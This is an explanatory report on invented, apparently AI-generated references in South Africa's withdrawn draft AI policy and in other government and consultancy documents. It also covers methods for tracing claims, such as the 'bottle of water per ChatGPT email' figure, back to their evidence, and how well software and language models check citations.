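The 86-page draft would have created a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson, a safety institute, and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI when liability is hard to establish. The department started from a policy framework it had issued in August 2024, on which it received 32 written submissions. It also did desk research, drew on a working group, and consulted universities, companies, civil society and other departments. Cabinet approved the text on 25 March 2026. On 9 April the acting director-general signed the foreword, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, signed the notice of publication.

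The department described this process as "evidence-based", but none of the steps it listed involved looking up the references. In September Malatsi conceded that nobody had examined the bibliography, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He also insisted that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Both statements are believable, because a minister's office reads a draft for what it commits the government to do, and everyone who signs can assume that somebody earlier checked the sources.

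### Who found the invented references

The news site News24 broke the story on 24 April with *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters went through the policy's whole reference list, searched for the articles and wrote to journal editors. They published five examples.

| Title in the draft (shortened) | Journal named | What News24 established |
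|---|---|---|
| Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI | *AI Policy Journal* | no trace of the journal or the article |
| Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa | *South African Journal of Philosophy* | managing editor: never published |
| Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa | *Journal of African Law* | not in the issue cited |
| Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies | *AI & Society* | editor-in-chief could not locate it |
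| The Impact of AI on Social Justice | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | managing editor: never published |

The editors' replies are the best evidence, because an editor can say what a journal has published, while a failed search may only mean the database is incomplete. News24 concluded that at least six references were invented but could not give an exact total.

Two other people reported similar findings. Tyronne McCrindle, who runs Article One, a South African organisation that promotes public participation in government, had been asking the minister for more time to comment on the draft. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he writes that after someone told him about a fictitious journal in the list, he found six suspect sources and wrote to the minister about them. Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI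 Policy* reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin found at least four non-existent citations with software he had built to look for them.

The counts of six, six and four are compatible, but they don't independently confirm a total, because all three checkers worked from the same list and McCrindle started from a tip that may have come from the same discovery. No one has published a verdict on every entry. Two more entries in the draft resemble the five in the table. Each is an article on AI in South Africa or Africa, in a named journal, with page numbers and no link. News24 mentioned neither, and both may be real.

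### From "minor discrepancies" to withdrawal

The department told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies", which it said did not affect the draft's substance or integrity. On Saturday 25 April Malatsi announced that he had asked the director-general to investigate, as The Citizen reported in *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. He withdrew the draft the next day. *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, reprints his statement, in which he contradicted his department, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and called the episode "a major embarrassment", according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*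 (2026).

The formal withdrawal took longer. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported that Cabinet approved it in early June, and the department gazetted the *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on 12 June. The comment period had ended on 10 June, so the invitation to comment on a discredited text technically stood until after the deadline.

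By mid-June the department had suspended two officials as a precaution and its inquiry was still open, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The department planned to send a new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. But the redraft is now due before Cabinet by March 2027, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026), and it will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). On 24 November, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that officials had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new text. Some MPs are considering a dedicated AI law instead.

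The mistake therefore caused a delay of about a year. Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions to the department. Looking up the other 39 at five minutes each would have taken a little over three hours.

### Did a language model write them?

The articles in the table do not exist, or at least nobody can find them where the draft placed them. The inference that a language model produced them is a good one, because most of the references pair a plausible title with a real journal, as models' inventions typically do. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* called one of them "definitely an AI hallucination". He could be certain that his journal had never published the article, but he could not know who or what had made it up.

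Malatsi was more careful, calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". He did not name a tool or a person, or say when the references had entered the text. A commentary in Stuff asked the department for these details, and asked which sections of the policy the references had affected.

The reference list suggests that somebody pasted in a batch of references from a single source and then put the list in alphabetical order. Of the 39 entries that are not submissions, 11 have their titles in quotation marks, including all five that News24 named. None of the 11 has a link or a DOI, and one runs two unrelated works together. The source could have been a chatbot's answer. It could also have been a consultant's memo or one of the public submissions, in which case the department may have copied an AI model's mistakes without using a model itself.

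News reports soon dropped the distinction. Reuters wrote that the sources "appeared to have been AI-generated", under the headline *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Headlines in Techdirt and The Next Web, including *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, claimed that AI had written the policy itself, though neither outlet had any evidence for this beyond the references.

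Other details changed too. News24's "at least six" was a minimum, but ITWeb wrote "as many as six", which suggests a maximum. The Next Web described all 67 entries as academic citations, although 28 are submissions from organisations and individuals such as Eskom and Microsoft. It also reported that the journals were real, although News24 had found no trace of one, and dated the withdrawal a day late. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote that at least 10% of the references to academic sources were fictitious. Six of 67 is 9%, so this is slightly too high for the whole list. Only 16 entries name a journal, and the five fictitious ones in the table are 31% of those, so it is far too low for academic sources.

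### What the references were doing there

The first half of the draft, which includes the plans for new institutions and for governance, has 24 footnotes, and none of them cites any of the five articles in the table. This suggests that the invented references made the document look researched without supporting any particular sentence.

The genuine footnotes add little evidence either. Twenty-two of the 24 support textbook definitions of artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning. One cites a paper on predicting Nepal's stock market to support the statement that machine learning can help people make decisions. The proposed insurance fund has no footnote, only a comparison with South Africa's fund for road accidents. The draft's projection that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030 also has no footnote. Verifying all 67 references would not have revealed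 these omissions.

The draft organises its whole case for a policy around a framework called the Futures Triangle, which footnote 23 credits to a 2008 journal article by Inayatullah. That article is not in the reference list, which has a different one by Inayatullah from 2023. The mismatch may be a slip. News24 checked the reference list, so its review would not have covered the footnote.

The invented references still misled readers about how much local research supported the policy, which the department had promised would suit South Africa's own history and inequalities. Of the 16 entries that name a journal, seven are about AI in South Africa or Africa as a whole, and five of those seven are the invented ones in the table. The other nine are general works on subjects such as deep learning and digital trends. The list also includes real local material, such as a working paper on digital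 platforms and jobs and the report of a presidential commission.

Commentators disagreed about what followed. racheladamsward argued in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment* that the provisions were substantive and came out of a long consultation. Fasken expected the government's approach to stay much the same because the 2024 framework was still in place. If the references supported nothing, the department could have deleted them without changing anything else and issued a correction.

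The economic historian Johan Fourie, who had checked three of the references for News24, gave the main reason against that: doubt would spread from the references to the rest of the document. That doubt is reasonable, because invented references show that nobody checked one part of the text. This makes it more likely that nobody checked other parts, including statements with no source. It does not mean the proposals are bad.

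The draft also had faults beyond its references. McCrindle complained that it ignored jurisdiction over global technology companies, even though Google and Meta were already disputing whether South African law applied to them. The University of Johannesburg opinion piece *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* pointed out that the draft gave the department of higher education no part in carrying out the policy. The withdrawal delayed public comment on these issues until March 2027 at the earliest.

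### When the footnotes had to carry the argument

In a US case from the same year, invented references had a more important role. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued new funding conditions for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. Grant recipients would have to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Seven footnotes supported the idea. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes what happened when affected organisations went to court.

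Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up all seven and reported her findings in a sworn declaration. Two of the articles did not seem to exist. Three had real authors, but the journals named had not published them. The authors had written similarly titled articles elsewhere that did not support the department's claims. One concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on adolescent decision-making. Talmor did not challenge the remaining two.

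On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims the department had cited them for, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that the department had used AI. His information about the references came from the plaintiffs' side, but a lawyer who misreported a journal article under oath would be easy to expose because anyone can look the article up. Crosscheck overstated the finding when it wrote that five of the seven "were not real". By its own list, two were wholly invented and the other three were wrong in different ways.

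These footnotes mattered because Congress had reserved three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation had already proved effective. The department applied the new requirement to that portion too, so it needed studies that it did not have. It conceded in the same notice that body literacy education had almost no standards nationwide. Cooper accepted that the department could form its own views on teenage pregnancy, but not that it could impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. Without the five footnotes, the department had very little left to explain the new requirement.

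### Consultants and other agencies

In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" assessment of children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven studies cited in the report did not exist. One supposed author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, confirmed that she had not written the paper credited to her. The Washington Post then found that some of the links contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to its citations. This is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to gather references, but it does not prove that ChatGPT produced those seven. The White House blamed formatting and replaced the references.

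Two reports that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for governments contained false references. One was a review, for which it charged the Australian government about A$440,000, of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version, from October 2025, disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, though the company did not blame the model for the errors. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. In November 2025 The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for that Canadian province. Deloitte replied that it had used AI to support a small number of citations but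 not to write the report.

In both cases, the recommendations stayed the same after the invented references were removed. Officials and companies offer this as reassurance, but it also implies that the references had not shaped the recommendations. Rudge noticed that the corrected Australian report sometimes replaced one invented work with several real ones, and took this as a sign that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. A writer who finds supporting evidence after making a claim may still be right, but is likely to overlook evidence against it.

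ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a report in which 26 of 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong. That figure isn't comparable to the 9% from South Africa, because a wrong footnote isn't necessarily an invented one. Cybersecurity reports cite many company blogs and news pages, which disappear or move. An archived copy can show that a dead link once led to a real page, but a link to a page that nobody ever published is an invented reference. A count of faulty footnotes doesn't separate these two kinds of error, and it isn't evidence of how the text was written.

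### What the reviewers missed, and why there is no rate

Cabinet had approved the South African document, the White House had issued the health assessment, and paying clients had accepted Deloitte's reports. Outsiders found the errors after publication, in most cases just by searching for a title or writing to an editor. They also had motives or knowledge that an internal reviewer lacks. McCrindle was campaigning for a longer consultation, Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit, and Rudge knew the academic field well enough to recognise that a colleague had never written one of the cited books.

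This is also why we can't tell from the known cases how common the problem is. If people found six documents with invented references by checking 60, the rate would be 10%, but if they checked 6,000, it would be 0.1%. Nobody knows how many they checked, because a journalist who looks up every footnote in a white paper and finds them all sound has no story to publish. People are also more likely to check some documents than others. An AI policy with fake references makes a better story than a fisheries policy with them, and a contested grant condition attracts lawyers who will read the footnotes.

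Feedbagel's *AI hallucinations force South Africa to withdraw national AI policy*, a news aggregator page, also lists an item about two officials at South Africa's home affairs department who were suspended over AI hallucinations in an immigration policy paper. The aggregator is a weak source, but if the item is right, a second case in the same country could mean that South African officials are unusually careless, or that one discovery has prompted people there to look for others.

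Measuring how often government documents contain invented references would require someone to pick documents at random, check every reference in them and publish the result even if it is unremarkable. The sample would not have to be enormous. If a check of 300 documents found no invented references, the true share of documents containing them would very probably be below 1%. If six of the 300 contained them, the estimate would be around 2%.

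## How can a reader trace a claim back to its evidence?

Reporters exposed fake citations in South Africa's draft AI policy by searching for the titles and writing to editors. Those checks were enough because the works did not exist. Most weak claims cite real documents, so an analyst has to open each one and compare it with the text that cites it.

1. Write down the exact claim, including the number, what it measures, the place and period, and any "may" or "up to".
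2. Open the cited work, if possible in the version that the citing author used.
3. Find the passage that supports the claim and copy it beside the first wording. If there is none, record that.
4. If the passage relies on another document, open that one too, and continue until a document reports data or the trail ends.
5. Check whether anyone has retracted, withdrawn, corrected or disowned a document in the chain.
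6. Compare the scope and date of the evidence with those of the claim.
7. Trace other documents that seem to confirm the claim, and count the independent roots.
8. Grade what is left, and rewrite the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence.

Writing a claim out can show, before any tracing, that it is too ambiguous to compare with a source. A reader of *AI's thirst for water* (2025), a UK government blog post, commented that its figures could be annual or monthly, and that a 40% gap between demand and supply could refer to AI, the UK or the world.

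### From a policy page to a newspaper

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to answer a question is a good test of the procedure. One version appears in *Data Centers and Water Consumption*, from the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), a US non-profit that informs policymakers. It credits scientists at the University of California, Riverside, with an estimate that "each 100-word AI prompt" uses about one bottle, or 519 millilitres. The analyst therefore starts by recording 519 ml for a 100-word prompt to any AI system, with no date stated.

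A search for the number leads to a September 2024 Washington Post article, *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, for which Verma and Tan worked with the Riverside researchers to estimate how much water ChatGPT used when GPT-4 wrote a 100-word email. Two days later, Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, repeated the result as 519 ml. EESI changed "GPT-4" to "AI" and gave 100 words as the length of the user's prompt instead of the chatbot's answer, although a 100-word prompt can produce one line or a ten-page report.

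In their methodology note, Verma and Tan state that Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at Riverside, calculated the figures for an average American data centre. They refer readers to a paper by his group for the full method.

### The calculation in the paper

That paper, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimates the water use of GPT-3, an older model. Data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and power plants evaporate more to generate the electricity, so the estimate has two parts:

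water per request = server energy × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

The overhead factor accounts for electricity that the data centre uses on things other than servers. For the average US location, Li and colleagues assume 0.004 kWh per request, 0.55 litres of cooling water per kWh, an overhead of 1.17 and 3.142 litres per kWh at power plants:

0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres

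This is 16.9 ml, of which 2.2 ml evaporates at the data centre and 14.7 ml at power plants. A half-litre bottle therefore covers 29.6 requests. The number ranges from 10.5 in Washington state to 70.4 in Ireland, and Li and colleagues summarise it as roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. (Half a litre is also 16.9 US fluid ounces, by coincidence, so anyone comparing documents should check the units.)

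The inputs have their own sources. Microsoft published the cooling and overhead figures, and the power-plant figure comes from a World Resources Institute guide. The energy figure comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which estimated 0.4 kWh for 100 pages of text without explaining how. Li and colleagues think the true figure could be several times higher. They cite 0.016 kWh per request for Falcon-180B, a model of similar size. At that rate, a bottle would cover only about seven requests.

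The paper doesn't support the Post's claim because it gives no figure for GPT-4 or for an email. A medium-length response in the paper is 150 to 300 words, longer than the email, yet the email supposedly used about 31 times as much water.

### A result without a published calculation

In *I might have found the specific way*, a critic's reconstruction of the claim, Masley writes that the Post assumed 140 watt-hours (0.14 kWh) per email, 35 times the GPT-3 figure. Li and colleagues' formula then gives 592 ml if the 140 Wh covers only the servers, and 506 ml if it already includes overhead. Neither is 519 ml, so Ren must have used slightly different inputs.

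Ren has since explained part of the calculation to Sentient for its article *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, which urges readers to worry more about meat. He wrote that the energy figure came from EcoLogits, which estimates the footprint of AI services, and the water figures from technology companies. He called the result "time-specific, assumption-based" and said that nobody should use it to describe ChatGPT in general or current systems.

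Masley instead thinks Ren got the estimate by multiplying the energy use of Llama-3-70B, an open model, by about 26, because GPT-4 reportedly had 26 times as many parameters. Ren did mention on a podcast that he interpolated from small models. But GPT-4 reportedly used only about a sixth of its parameters at a time, and Masley concludes that the estimate was 50 to 250 times too high. He got that range by multiplying several errors together, though he concedes they are not fully independent. His simpler check is more convincing. A server that draws 10 kW would have to spend 50 seconds on a single email to use 140 Wh, but such servers handle many requests at once.

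The 519 ml figure traces back to a newspaper article that gives the result without the calculation, so the analyst does not need to settle which account is right.

### Corrections, scope and shared roots

A search of retraction databases would find nothing, because the figure never appeared in a journal. Ren's warning against using it is in an email that Sentient quoted.

Some readers may nevertheless think the figure passed peer review, because News Times' *AI's secret water crisis* (2026) credits it to a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. But the magazine's version of Li and colleagues' paper gives the GPT-3 figure of 10 to 50 responses per bottle of water. This is citation laundering, though it may have been an honest mix-up between two figures from the same group. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* credits the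 same publication but wrongly says a single GPT-3 query uses a whole bottle.

The date and version of the source also matter. HOLO quoted the researchers as writing in 2023 that ChatGPT used a bottle of water "for a simple conversation of 20-50 questions and answers". A leaflet, Indiana Geological and Water Survey's *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a single conversation as using a bottle, which matches that wording except that it omits the length. Tom's Hardware's *Just Five ChatGPT Queries Can Use 16oz of Water, Say Researchers* reported an early estimate of as few as five queries per bottle at Microsoft's data centre in Iowa. The current version of the paper gives an average of 33 queries per bottle for Iowa.

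Comparing the scope of a claim with that of its source also catches small changes of wording. Li and colleagues project that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, but that only 0.38 to 0.60 billion will evaporate and count as consumption. News Times reports the larger amount as AI's consumption, an elevenfold overstatement. *Water use in AI and Data Centres*, a report by Kenny on a UK government site, compares the projected withdrawals with half of the UK's annual "consumption", whereas Li and colleagues compared them with withdrawals.

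Several apparent confirmations come from the same source. Fortune's *How much water does AI use* cites the Post, and Masley found the claim even on Snopes, a fact-checking site. SlashGear's *How Much Water Does ChatGPT Use* describes a paper on African data centres that estimated up to 2.6 litres for a GPT-4 email, but Ren and Li are among its authors.

An official US figure is harder to trace to its source. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* reports an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that 250 million queries a day would use 1,100,836 gallons. At 3.785 litres per gallon, that is 16.67 ml per query, exactly a thirtieth of a half-litre bottle. Li and colleagues estimate a US average of 29.6 queries per bottle, so the office probably rounded their figure to 30 and calculated from there.

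### What the newer figures include

| Source | System | Water per response | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, US average | 16.9 ml | cooling and power plants |
| Verma and Tan | GPT-4, 100-word email | 519 ml | cooling and power plants |
| OpenAI's chief executive, June 2025 | average ChatGPT query | 0.32 ml | not stated |
| Google, August 2025 | median Gemini text prompt | 0.26 ml | cooling only |
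| Mistral AI, July 2025 | 400-token answer | 45 ml | life-cycle assessment |
| EcoLogits, quoted by Sentient | email by ChatGPT 5.5 | 6.11 ml | not stated |

The Google figure is the only one based on measurements across a working service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. They subtracted 0.02 Wh of overhead and multiplied the rest by the 1.15 litres of water per kWh that Google's data centres consume, which gives about 0.25 ml, or 0.26 ml with unrounded inputs. They left out model training and power-plant water, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) also points out. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers think the figure is far higher when power-plant water is counted.

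At the US average, generating 0.24 Wh evaporates 0.75 ml of water. Adding this to the 0.26 ml that Elsworth and colleagues report for cooling brings the estimated total to about 1 ml, which is still only a five-hundredth of a bottle. They also compare their cooling-only figure with 50 ml from Li and colleagues, which is the top of the range and includes water evaporated by power plants. The cooling-only figure for GPT-3 is 2.2 ml, about eight times the 0.26 ml.

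OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave no method for his water figure. He also put the average query at 0.34 Wh, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) and Elsworth and colleagues. Together, the two figures imply 0.95 litres of water per kWh. That is close to Google's rate for cooling and well below what US power plants alone evaporate, so his figure probably leaves out power plants too. Kanchwala, in *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use*, reports that Altman has since said about 38,000 queries use as much water as one almond, while admitting that this might not be exact. If he assumed 0.32 ml per query, counting power plants would cut the number of queries per almond to about 9,000.

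Independent researchers mostly have to estimate because they cannot measure the companies' servers. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* uses published tests of Llama models to estimate 0.42 Wh for a page of text, which Li and colleagues' formula converts to about 1.8 ml of water. The EcoLogits figure is higher, but 85 times lower than the estimate that Ren says he based on the same organisation's data in 2024. Ren attributes the fall to changes in method and newer data.

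These figures are for typical short exchanges. Google's median is a poor guide to the most demanding prompts, and an AI agent that works for hours will use far more.

### The finished record

| Link | Wording | Evidence | What changed from the link below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EESI | 519 ml per "100-word AI prompt" | none of its own | email became prompt, GPT-4 became AI |
| Verma and Tan, 2024 | a bottle per 100-word GPT-4 email | result without calculation | different model, about 31 times the water |
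| Li and colleagues, 2023 | a bottle per 10–50 GPT-3 responses | formula with cited inputs | page became request |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, 2020 | 0.4 kWh per 100 pages | unexplained estimate | start of chain |

The bottle-of-water claim is badly sourced and, going by the newer figures, almost certainly false for an ordinary query to a current chatbot. For it to be true, Google's measurement would have to be about 500 times too low. It is more defensible to say that a short text prompt in 2025 probably used a few millilitres of water or less, including water used for cooling and electricity, and that most of the evidence comes from companies or from models of their systems.

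### What existing aids catch

Health researchers use a scheme called GRADE to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Graders mark it down for bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or unpublished results, and can mark it up for reasons such as a very large effect. The bottle claim would rate very low because it applies one undocumented estimate for GPT-4 to all AI. But GRADE is designed for questions such as whether a treatment works. It grades studies, so it doesn't show whether a policy document quoted them correctly. It also works best after a systematic review, which can take many months.

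The Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a quicker method for claims about what AI systems can do. An analyst first decides whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The analyst then states the claim and checks whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, measures the intended ability, applies in other settings, and takes account of how people will use the result.

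Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but it does not establish general reasoning ability, as developers have sometimes claimed. Their method can catch an inflated claim even when every citation is accurate. However, it assumes that the reported score is genuine, and they call their own ratings subjective.

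In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) proposes 14 best practices that readers can also use as questions about a study. They are needed because differences in study design alone changed the result of his US case study about 24-fold. One design choice is whether to count evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Masley estimates that leaving it out would cut Washington state's figure from 47.5 ml per request to about 5.5 ml.

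Retraction databases are the quickest aid to use, taking perhaps a minute or two per reference, but they don't cover withdrawn reports or informal warnings such as Ren's.

### Checks before publication

An evidence statement is a short note beside a finding that gives its source, date and limits. It moves some of the work of tracing a claim from readers to writers. Elsworth and colleagues list what their measurement leaves out, so an analyst can adjust it. But a statement can look complete and still cite a paper that lacks the relevant calculation, as the Post's note shows. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that before a system is deployed in a critical area such as healthcare, its developers state which claims their tests are meant to support and why.

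Someone other than the author should also check the references. If it takes five minutes to confirm that a source exists and half an hour to confirm that it supports the claim, the 492 footnotes in the ENISA report would take 41 hours to check for existence and 246 hours to check for support. ENISA corrected some links after outsiders complained, according to CISAC, but by then readers had already used the report.

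A publisher with less time could check 30 footnotes at random, which would take two and a half hours. If 5.3% of all footnotes are wrong, as in that report, the chance of finding at least one error is about 80%. One error would justify checking the rest. Random checks can miss the few claims that a decision depends on, so those should all get a support check, which would take ten hours for 20 claims.

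### When to stop

An analyst can skip a claim that would not affect the decision. A planning authority considering a data centre needs the site's expected water use, particularly on hot days, not a figure per query. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) notes that two data centres running the same AI workload can have very different water footprints, depending on their cooling and local power supply.

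Tracing is also unnecessary if even the claim's most extreme value would not change the decision. Suppose a ministry is considering a ban on chatbots to save water, and 1,000 staff each use one to write ten short emails a day. At 519 ml per email, they would use 5,190 litres a day. According to Sentient, producing a kilogram of beef takes 925 litres, so the ban would save less water each day than it takes to produce six kilograms of beef. If the ministry would not impose a ban to save that much, it need not find out whether the true figure is 500 times smaller.

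Tracing can stop when the analyst has read the primary source's data and method, or when the trail reaches unpublished material. If the material is unpublished, the author is worth emailing once. Ren, for example, explained his estimate when a reporter asked. If no answer comes, the analyst should record that no evidence is available for the original claim, and either leave the number out or say that it is unsupported.

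## How well do software and language models check citations?

A person would need about 246 hours to check whether the sources cited in the ENISA report's 492 footnotes support its claims, so publishers have good reason to want software that can do it. Software can check both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

### Matching a reference to a record

Software first extracts the references from a document and splits each one into title, authors, year and identifier. If there is a DOI or an arXiv number, it looks that up and compares the record with the reference. Otherwise it searches Crossref, OpenAlex or a similar index by title and scores the results. For Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), a Dutch research group took the five highest-ranked results from each database and accepted a title that was at least 90% similar,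 to allow for spelling mistakes. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a free tool that also scores authors, year and venue. The tool does not filter by year, because the search would then miss the paper if the reference gave the wrong year.

Tran and colleagues built a pipeline to classify the evidence cited in comments to US regulators, and errors enter at each stage. Finding invented references would involve the same early steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, extracted the citations, and the researchers compared its output with 4,813 passages that people had marked in 101 documents. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that the model finds. Both were 0.81 for footnotes and reference entries. For sentences that contain citations, precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.90. The model did worst on authors' affiliations, with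 a recall of 0.65. These scores count near-matches as correct.

About 2,500 citations contained a DOI or arXiv number. For the others, Tran and colleagues queried Crossref and accepted only matches with a confidence score of at least 0.90, which identified another 770. They searched for the rest in OpenAlex, using details the model had parsed from the reference, and a manual review of 161 of these found 141 correct (88%). If extraction and matching errors are unrelated, then of 100 footnoted papers that Crossref cannot match confidently, about 81 are extracted successfully and 71 are linked to the right record.

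Their rules left 2,714 citations of all kinds unclassified. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for each one and rated its confidence by how well the source it found matched the citation. Tran and colleagues kept only the 1,355 high-confidence results, about half. They checked 623 of those by hand, and 620 were correct. The model covered more than half of the actual citations, because 752 of the rejected items were explanatory footnotes that cited nothing. But the 99.5% accuracy applies only to the high-confidence results, and it does not measure whether the sources support the comments.

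### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a report has 500 references, 10 of them invented, and a checker flags 95% of invented references and 4% of real ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the invented references and 19.6 of the 490 real ones. Only about a third of these roughly 29 flags are correct, although the checker classifies about 96% of all the references correctly. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many references are invented.

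| Invented among 500 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 47.5 | 18.0 | 73% |
| 10 (2%) | 9.5 | 19.6 | 33% |
| 0.7 (0.14%) | 0.7 | 20.0 | 3% |

The checker is still useful. At five minutes each, a person can look up the 29 flagged references in under two and a half hours, compared with almost 42 hours for all 500. On average, about 0.5 of the 471 unflagged references would be invented. But it would be a mistake to publish 29 as the number of invented references, or to accuse the author based only on a flag.

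Current tools wrongly flag far more than 4%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors, such as a wrong title or DOI.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that are right |
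|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Almost a third of these references were bad, so the last column looks better than it would in ordinary use. At the same error rates, RefChecker would flag about 258 of the 500 references in the example, and fewer than 4% of those flags would be right. The test covered only three documents, however, and the tools did better on some input formats than others. Language models used as checkers can also flag many genuine references. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught many invented references in one test but also flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. *GhostCite* (2026) designed a similar test with 50 valid and 50 invalid references, a mix unlikely in any real bibliography.

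False flags come mainly from faulty extraction and gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of the references they checked in a first pass through Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The unmatched 4.9% was many times the share they eventually estimated to be invented, so most of those references were real.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes errors in his own citation audit. The first version of his preprint reported that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of language model research could not be resolved, which he took as evidence of widespread invention. He then repeated the audit using the surveys' source files instead of PDFs, did not treat failed lookups as proof that references did not exist, and settled doubtful cases by hand. He found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations he had originally counted as phantoms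 was invented. One cause of the error was a search pattern that captured text past the end of each DOI, producing identifiers that did not resolve. Anyone who cited the first version for the 17% figure cited a result that İlter has since rejected.

His first audit also missed real cases. It had extracted no citations from the papers that contained nine of the 13 invented references. A different but overlapping group of nine combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of that group had the real work's correct arXiv number. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of that group.

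Large audits are hard to validate for the same reason. The *Lancet* study of biomedical papers found about 4 fabricated references per 100,000 checked. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who noted that the researchers had validated their AI-assisted method on 500 records but given few details. A random sample of 500 references would probably contain no fabricated ones, so it could show how often the method flags real references but not how often it misses fabricated ones. The value of the test therefore depends on how the researchers chose the records.

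Some designs limit the effect of a model's mistakes. Data School let a language model with web search accept as real the references that the databases had missed, but did not let it label any as invented. *CiteAudit* (2026) assigns one model to plan the searches and another to judge the results. It also instructs the judging model to reject a reference if the only trace of it is in another paper's bibliography, because invented works can appear in Google Scholar when other papers cite them.

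### Judging whether a source supports a claim

A support check takes more steps, and most current systems follow roughly the same order.

1. Software splits the text into claims and pairs each with its citation.
2. It downloads the cited source and extracts the text.
3. It converts the claim and each section of the source into numerical representations of their meaning, and picks the sections closest to the claim.
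4. A language model reads those sections and gives a verdict, such as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not supported.

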